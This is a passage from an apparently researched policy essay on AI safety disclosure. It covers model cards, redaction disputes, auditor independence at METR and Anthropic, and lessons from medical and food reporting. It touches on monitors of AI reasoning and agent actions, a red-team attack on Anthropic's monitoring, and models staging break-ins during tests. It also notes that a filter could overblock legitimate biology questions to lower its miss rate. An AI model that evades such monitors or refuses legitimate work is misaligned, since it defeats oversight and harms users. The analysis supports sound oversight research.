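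The 75.2% figure probably overstates how many cards contain useful safety information. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories, which they took from NIST guidance. A card counted in a category if it contained at least one of that category's keywords, some of which are very common. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's "coding capabilities" would count. The environmental list includes any word beginning with "environment", which would pick up instructions for setting up a programming environment.

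This probably explains why 256 of the 500 models appeared to address weapons risks. Chae and colleagues found that even cards that did discuss safety often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer had tested or when the protections failed.

A search limited to cards can also miss information that a developer has published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 models that write computer code, looking at ethical sourcing, including carbon emissions, rather than safety. Reading technical papers and other documents as well as the cards reduced the share of questions with no evidence from 55% to 34%. None of the cards used Hugging Face's standard field for carbon emissions, although some of the technical papers reported them. Safety information might be scattered in the same way, which would make cards a poor guide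 to what a developer has done, though still a fair guide to what a busy user is likely to find.

Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords in its documentation. The developer was a much better predictor. Documentation for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain many keywords, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A computer comparison of the full text also found that documentation from the same developer tended to be similar.

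Keyword counts partly measure length, so some of this difference may exist because Meta and Google write longer cards. But the overall pattern is plausible, because a company usually writes its cards from a template and reuses much of the text. The sample therefore also contains fewer independent decisions than cards. Qwen models made up 19.2% of it (96 models), so Alibaba could improve almost a fifth of the cards by changing one template. Alibaba already has a usage policy on its website, but the cards do not mention it.

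Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand is not driving better documentation. Their data fit this conclusion but don't prove it, since downloads measure demand for a model, not requests for a better model card. Still, the weak relationship between downloads and documentation quality means that a model's popularity is a poor sign of how well it is documented.

Researchers have proposed a "safety card" to replace vague warnings. Developers would record how often the model refuses harmful requests when people ask directly, rephrase the request, disguise it as fiction or approach it gradually over several messages. They would also estimate how much effort it takes to remove the protections. This estimate is especially important for models with open weights, because a high refusal rate offers little reassurance if someone can undo it with an hour of retraining.

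The card also has a section on a model's "heritage". Developers often train a new model on an older one's answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's refusal habits and blind spots. A user who knew a model's heritage could check whether it shared the older model's weaknesses. Anyone who retrained the model would have to test it again and update the card, since the original results apply only to the original release.

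Chae and colleagues make the template's section for numerical safety benchmarks optional because they consider a model's origins more important. This choice is less convincing, because origins help explain where a weakness came from but not how often the protections fail. A developer could describe its training history in detail, leave out the benchmark numbers and give users little idea of how the model will respond to attempts at misuse.

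### Do the newest reports change the picture?

In 2026, the leading developers published details that came too late for the 2025 surveys and are much more informative than a list of mechanisms. OpenAI gave a time limit for stopping a research model and broke down the results of its child-safety classifier by race, even though one result was poor. Anthropic reported which of its cyber filters would have blocked the break-ins its models committed during tests.

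Anthropic and OpenAI were already two of the three companies with published efficacy results in the 2025 Index, so their later disclosures don't show that the industry as a whole has improved. Nobody appears to have scored the other companies again on the same questions, so it is unclear whether more than three now publish such results. Even the leading companies haven't published basic figures for some mechanisms, such as a detection rate for Anthropic's monitors of its models' internal activity.

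*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit published in November, looks in more detail at a single mechanism, the monitoring of models' written reasoning. It uses five indicators to measure how well Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported on this monitoring in their latest system cards and published research.

The disclosure they considered most notable was in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where OpenAI reported how much detection improved when monitors could read the model's written reasoning. No developer had previously reported this as part of a standard model release, and most companies in the 2025 Index lacked this kind of evidence. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of misbehaviour when it sees only a model's actions, and 85% when it can also read the reasoning. Detection would then fall by 25 percentage points if a later model stopped writing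 its reasoning down.

The choice of the five indicators depended partly on judgement. Two authors scored possible indicators from 1 to 5, with only the lowest and highest scores defined, and then consulted outside researchers. Another team might have picked different indicators and looked for different figures in the same cards.

Like the larger surveys, the audit could assess only what the companies had made public. A developer might keep excellent monitoring data private, or might have published only the one result that looked good. The audit recommends repeating the assessment with deeper access, either through evaluators who work inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation.

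## What may be kept secret, and who checks the rest?

If a developer doesn't publish a monitor's detection rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer never measured it, got a bad result, or had a good reason to keep it private. Four reasons can justify secrecy: the information could help attackers, reveal trade secrets, expose the developer to lawsuits, or help rivals build more powerful models sooner. Each reason applies to some facts but leaves others that the developer could safely publish, as the invented examples in this table illustrate.

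| Reason | What the developer could publish | What it could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Helping attackers | "Testers reached a server holding the weights in two of 40 simulated break-ins. We have closed both routes." | The routes and the server's settings |
| Trade secrets | "Our cyber filter missed 2% of 7,500 harmful requests." | The filter's design and training data |
| Legal liability | "The filter was off for nine hours on 4 May, and about 300 harmful requests got answers." | Customers' names and the lawyers' advice |
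| Speeding up rivals | "Our models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI helps with the research." | Which research tasks AI speeds up, and how |

The strongest reason to keep a detail secret is that it would help attackers. This applies to the wording of a jailbreak that still works and the exact signals that trigger a monitor. It doesn't apply to the fact that testers found a weakness, how long they took, or whether the developer has fixed it. For example, METR's *Updates* describes work published in March 2026 in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Attackers can't tell from this where the vulnerabilities are.

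Publishing a very high miss rate could help attackers choose a target for a while, so it is reasonable for a developer to delay publication briefly to make repairs. But determined attackers can estimate the rate by testing the system themselves, which a customer such as the hospital is much less likely to do.

Trade secrets cover how a developer builds a model or a filter, including its data, training methods and computing power, but they are a poor reason for hiding how well the finished product works. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR largely accepted the labels, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It also thought that publishing any of the five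 would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Weighing the harm to the company against the value to readers is a sensible test for any redaction.

Legal liability is the weakest reason for secrecy. As Wan and colleagues suggested, published evidence of risk could help customers who later sue. But the facts most useful in a lawsuit, such as when a filter stopped working and which products it affected, are often the ones customers most need. A developer can fairly keep its lawyers' advice private and, while it investigates a failure, its early guesses about the cause. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice. This would make it easier for outsiders to look for failures, and they want it designed so that someone is still liable for any harm.

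Keeping results from rivals differs from ordinary commercial secrecy because disclosure could also harm the public. If one company's research methods spread, every developer may move faster and have less time to improve its safety mechanisms. This is a reason to keep secret the methods and any internal measurements that would show rivals which methods work, but not the developer's overall estimate of its own speed or whether its models have crossed a capability threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting the public or its market share, since both are reasons to hide the same facts.

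### Who should receive what

A developer can share information with selected groups without making it public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send different kinds of information to government bodies, other developers, and independent experts from universities and civil society.

| Information | Examples | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
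|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, computing power, data, current and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes, if they contribute too | Yes |
| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards, monitoring, security standards, internal procedures that failed | Yes | Yes, if they contribute too | Yes |

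Under this scheme, the developer of Heron, the invented model that can break into poorly maintained networks, would tell only the government what it plans to train next. It would tell all three groups that its filters miss 2% of harmful cyber requests. If testers found a new jailbreak, other developers could check whether it also worked on their own filters. The scheme has no tier for customers, so the hospital official would still depend on Heron's model report and on whatever the three groups chose to publish or do.

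Other developers receive information only if they also contribute. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity. It gives companies a reason to join and prevents them from learning from rivals' mistakes without admitting their own. But a company could contribute a thin report and receive detailed ones, so somebody would have to set a minimum standard for reports.

The categories also overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. An alignment method can make a model both safer and more useful, so it could count as a mitigation that rivals may see or as a development secret kept from them. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is similarly hard to classify, because it is both a warning about a dangerous capability and a guide to building better models.

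Whoever receives confidential information has to be able to protect it. Kolt and colleagues list this first among the qualities a government recipient needs, before technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They also expect participating experts to keep information highly secure. This is difficult for small organisations. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing computer systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

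### How much an auditor can establish

Most of the public will never see the confidential tiers, so they need someone trustworthy to read the evidence and report what it supports. Attestations under STREAM serve this purpose for individual test details. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this for a company's overall safety and security, and propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

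| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with greater access and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
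| AAL-3 | More again, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Three METR staff co-wrote the audit proposal with Brundage, so the classification is not fully independent.

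METR's pre-release check of Mythos 5.1 shows how much an evaluator can depend on the company it is evaluating. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If a company in this position left out a damaging result, the evaluator might not notice. Only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule that out, and nobody yet knows how to do one.

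Even an accurate audit can mislead people who apply its findings too widely. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An auditor might examine a company's best-protected product and miss a riskier internal model. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for instance when an agent uses several tools in sequence. A company that protects its public service well might still secure its model weights badly.

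### Audit cards

To interpret an audit, readers need to know how the auditor worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record with six fields:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background
- **What:** the system and risk they examined, and what would make the findings obsolete
- **How:** their methods, and how they interpreted the results
- **Access and resources:** what they could see and test, and their time, computing power and funding
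- **Integrity:** how someone chose them, who paid them and what incentives they had
- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to request corrections

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can add all this to an existing report.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each field 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. They graded only the reporting, so an auditor who explained why nobody had reviewed the work could get a 2 for the field on review. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about integrity.

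The three reports that scored above zero for integrity came from developers, Cohere and Google. All seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero, although the value of an outside evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's independence. METR has since become more open about its independence. In a note at the start of its summary for Mythos 5.1, METR explains that it did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

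### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to the research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two other accounts, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), supply many of the details for an audit card.

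| Field | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Who | METR, a non-profit; staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| What | The rate at which Anthropic's models are improving, and AI's share in any acceleration |
| How | Analysis of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use; about fifteen interviews |
| Access and resources | Eleven weeks; scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics; no direct use of those models, which METR did not request; Anthropic could decline requests |
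| Integrity | No payment; free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Review | METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them; the public cannot check the redacted evidence |

The staff time adds up to about 27 weeks of one person's work. The access was deeper than in the Mythos 5.1 review and probably closer to AAL-2, although METR examined only one question and AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company's risks.

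METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, Anthropic's combined benchmark score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Not everyone on the team agreed.

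METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa recounts that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures.

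The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of an estimate of 1.97, but the difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". None of the four reasons for secrecy seems to apply to the omitted sentence about plausibly exceeding two, which Anthropic could have published without revealing anything about its methods.

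The wording matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

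### The argument over the redactions

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Because of the redactions, METR could publish its conclusions but much less of the evidence.

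METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. But METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, according to Brinsa, and noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

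Members of the UK Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

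The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger, at least given the reasons Anthropic has offered so far. The risk of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that doesn't build AI. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would protect the report and who would help its members interpret it. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the full report and tell the committee whether the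 evidence in it supports METR's conclusions.

### What a public reader can conclude

A reader can reasonably believe that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since October 2025. METR concluded this from internal data, and White writes that the company broadly agrees. Its agreement is weaker evidence than an admission of failure would be, because rapid progress can attract customers and investors, though it can also worry regulators.

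The amount of acceleration is much less certain. "About twice" is METR's judgement, and it rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see. The published benchmark analysis alone is consistent with anything from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another competent evaluator with the same access might have chosen a different figure.

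The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much they matter. METR also made redactions in its evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but METR's Lucas Sato said that none affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, METR's conclusions did depend on evidence it could not publish, and its table shows which conclusions readers have to take on trust.

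METR measured the speed of progress here, so the assessment cannot show whether Anthropic's safety mechanisms are strong enough. But safety assessments go out of date sooner when progress is faster. If models improve twice as fast, a developer that reassesses its protections every six months faces as much change between reviews as it used to face in a year.

### Auditors who need the company's permission

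Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might be refused access next time. That risk could lead it to soften its wording even if no one at the company makes a threat, and readers would have no way to tell.

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access and tokens. Access is probably a bigger worry than money, since METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet in October it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, workspace and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic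 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, while keeping the right to require some redactions. Such close access allows a thorough assessment but makes operational independence hard to achieve.

METR's record is some evidence that it can still criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. An internal survey was too small and too vague to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR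 did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

This record covers only work that companies allowed, so it can't show what an evaluator would have found at a company that refused access. METR's arrangement might also be hard to copy, because few organisations can afford months of unpaid work. Companies will hire the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 and those that the White House accord calls for.

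Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. An independent body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. In one possible model, every large developer would pay into a common fund, and the oversight body would choose each company's auditor.

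These measures deal better with money and careers than with access and redactions. A company could pay into the fund, accept an auditor it did not choose, and still withhold a document or delete the most important page of the findings. The standard contract could address this by letting auditors list the requests a company refused and state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. METR already had the second right at Anthropic.

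Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Her employer has an interest in the subject because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work, but the point is sound. If a second team could repeat METR's analysis on the same internal data, readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, even if the data stayed secret.

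Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors send full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A contract with that term would have settled in advance which officials could read METR's unredacted findings. Without one, Anthropic decides who can read findings about its own conduct.

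## Does disclosure make developers more transparent or their systems safer?

No published study appears to show that disclosure has made AI systems safer. Most research on disclosure measures something easier, such as how many companies publish a certain document. A law that required every developer to publish the miss rate of its cyber filters could have four effects, and achieving one would not guarantee the others.

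| Outcome | What success would look like | How the law could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish more | Every model report gives a miss rate | Some reports still leave it out |
| Readers understand and compare it | The hospital official picks the better-protected system | Each developer used different attacks, so the official picks the wrong one |
| The information is accurate | Outside testers get roughly the same miss rate | A developer reports 2%, but the filter misses 20% |
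| Developers act more safely | Filters improve, and fewer criminals get help | Developers choose easier tests and leave the filters as they were |

### Do developers publish more?

Voluntary commitments have led to very uneven disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on whether public evidence, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four.

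A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so it could have kept the others in private. Some high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, although half of the 16 companies don't make models that produce them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

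The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the transparency report covers 13 providers and four practices, which the researchers divided into 19 activities. The leading providers had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, but only moderate progress in the other three practices: supporting research on social impacts,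 reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The other providers had made limited progress in reporting incidents and violations.

The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Without data on how often harm occurs, researchers can't tell whether better disclosure reduces it. Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels.

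It is too early to tell what the new laws have changed. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no dedicated before-and-after study of California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, offers a weaker comparison. Of the 39 models it examined, 18 came from companies that had signed the EU Code. Signatories were more transparent overall, but nearly all of their advantage was in information about use and deployment, such as acceptable-use policies. They were no more open about training data or computing costs.

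The Code may not have caused even that difference. Most of the signatories sell access to their models and need usage policies anyway, while the other group included more research labs that release open weights. The comparison also misses whatever signatories tell the AI Office privately, and the Code directs most of the detail to that office.

Small developers seem to have responded very little to the EU's AI Act, at least in public. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face in September 2026. Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of these contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, and some only stated that users were responsible for obeying the law. The statements focused on who was responsible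 rather than how anyone had complied.

This was a single snapshot, so it can't show a trend. Many of the cards describe small projects with few or no duties under the Act, and a developer could publish everything the Act requires without naming the Act. Still, a reader would usually learn little about the underlying safety mechanisms from one of these statements.

Medicine provides stronger evidence that a reporting standard can make reports more complete. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a randomised trial, much as STREAM is for AI capability tests. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures than trials in other journals, although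 only five of the differences were statistically significant.

One of the five concerned whether researchers explained how they kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain this. If 30% of trials elsewhere did so, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would, a large improvement that still leaves nearly half the reports incomplete.

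None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse a checklist may already have had stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors also lead the CONSORT group. But a journal could count as endorsing CONSORT just by recommending it in its instructions to authors, so enforcing the checklist might have a larger effect.

### Can readers understand and use it?

The best direct test of whether AI documentation changes what readers do comes from Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) first surveyed the 32,111 models on the site that had model cards in October 2022. These were about 43% of all models on the site but accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, while only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% a section on evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar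 imbalance in a later sample of 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, but safety-critical subjects were often missing.

Developers may put more work into cards for models that are already popular, so the download figures don't show that good cards attract users. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

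The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. Downloads of the control models didn't change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload and should have reduced downloads of the control models too. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches. The experiment suggests that a good card can attract users, but not that it reliably does.

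The experiment also measured only downloads. A detailed card might help people choose a suitable model, or it might just make the model look more professional. A better test for safety would be to give two groups of buyers the same pair of models, show only one group the filters' miss rates, and see whether that group more often chose the better-protected model.

Readers also need to notice when a developer changes its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. The eight revisions that had such an account contained 392 material changes, and readers could not fully identify 252 of them (64%) from the account. For 134 of these, the developer named the general kind of commitment that changed but not the substance or direction of the change. The other 118 were not mentioned at all.

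The largest problem may be how developers summarise changes. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it had loosened some commitments in that revision, but readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from its account.

Zhu also comes closest to a before-and-after comparison for SB 53, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The share of changes that readers could not fully identify was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, and Zhu makes no causal claim. But a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing each change, so there is little reason to expect SB 53 to solve this problem.

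These percentages are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu resolved disagreements, so no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was also one of the companies studied. The models' codes often differed from the final codes on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part.

Simpler measures might help, though they can leave out important information. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* linked letter grades for restaurants with fewer outbreaks and numerical scores with more outbreaks, after adjusting for differences in how agencies detect them. The researchers suggest that people find letters easier to interpret. Their survey had few respondents, so it only modestly supports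 simple grades.

Different readers also need different measures. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that a benchmark score may be useful to a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a policymaker. A single grade would suit the hospital official, but a regulator would need to see the tests it was based on.

### Is the information accurate?

Requiring people to fill in a form does not ensure that they do so correctly. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly selected trials from three medical journals that require authors to submit a CONSORT checklist. Six trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, but none of their authors had used it. In five of the other six, the authors' answers did not fully match the paper.

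Only one of the 12 trials had the right checklist with accurate answers. The sample is small, but even if the true share were as high as 38%, which is possible, it would still be poor. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstood the questions, and that a completed checklist may have falsely reassured editors. A model report with every field filled in could falsely reassure a regulator in the same way.

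Food labels show what can happen when nobody checks regularly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that US regulators tested random samples in 1994 and found the wrong vitamin A and C content on the labels of 48% of products. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random testing. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

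Penalties can also make disclosures less useful if they punish only one kind of error. After US law began requiring companies to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies risk less by reporting too much than too little. AI developers could similarly list every conceivable hazard, which would protect them from complaints but make the serious hazards harder to find.

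The US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report their releases of certain chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases have fallen substantially, but the companies supply the figures and often estimate them, so pollution may not have fallen by the same amount. Similarly, a developer's reported miss rate could fall because the developer changed the test.

Shen and colleagues focus on training data, which outsiders can hardly check by using the finished model. Some claims about safety mechanisms are easier to test. If a developer reports that its public filter misses 2% of harmful requests, outside testers can send their own requests to see whether the figure is plausible, provided the developer doesn't suspend their accounts. They can't test weight security this way, or monitors that run only inside the company.

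A developer can also describe an accurate document misleadingly. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that greatly speed up AI research. Zhu recounts that an earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the revised version referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, although this threshold had become less precise.

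### Do developers act more safely?

Restaurant grades provide some of the best evidence that public disclosure can reduce harm. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared infection rates in New York City with those in the rest of the state before and after the city introduced letter grades. From 2011 to 2015, *Salmonella* infections fell by 5.3% a year in the city relative to the rest of the state, compared with the period before grading. Over five years, that would add up to a fall of about 24%.

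Comparing the city with the rest of the state helps rule out changes that affected both, but something else may have changed in the city at the same time. The grades also summarised city inspectors' findings, so the closest equivalent in AI would be an outside tester's grade for a company's filters rather than a score the company gives itself.

Inspection scores do not always reflect the risk of harm. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) studied 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks of foodborne disease had the same average scores as restaurants without them. None of the 12 most commonly recorded violations was a critical hazard. Inspectors' average scores also ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score could depend heavily on who inspected it.

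Scores for AI safety mechanisms could have both problems. A filter might score well on old jailbreaks but fail against a new one, and a skilled testing team might report a much higher miss rate for the same filter than a weak team would.

Hospital report cards show how disclosure can backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing results for heart surgery. In theory, patients would choose hospitals with better results, which would push the others to improve. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on older patients and found that the report cards led doctors and hospitals to be selective about which patients they treated. Care became more expensive and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients.

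Selecting patients is tempting because it can lower a surgeon's death rate without any improvement in the surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of death, and 20 very sick patients, who each have a 15% risk. On average, 4.6 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the expected death rate falls from 4.6% to 2%. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment leaves out.

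The report cards also did some good, because more of the sicker patients were treated at teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on patients and society was negative, at least in the short run. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reports that other research on public reporting in health care has found inconsistent effects.

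An AI developer could similarly lower its filter's published miss rate by blocking nearly every difficult question about biology, including those from doctors and researchers. Readers would notice only if the developer also published the filter's false-alarm rate.

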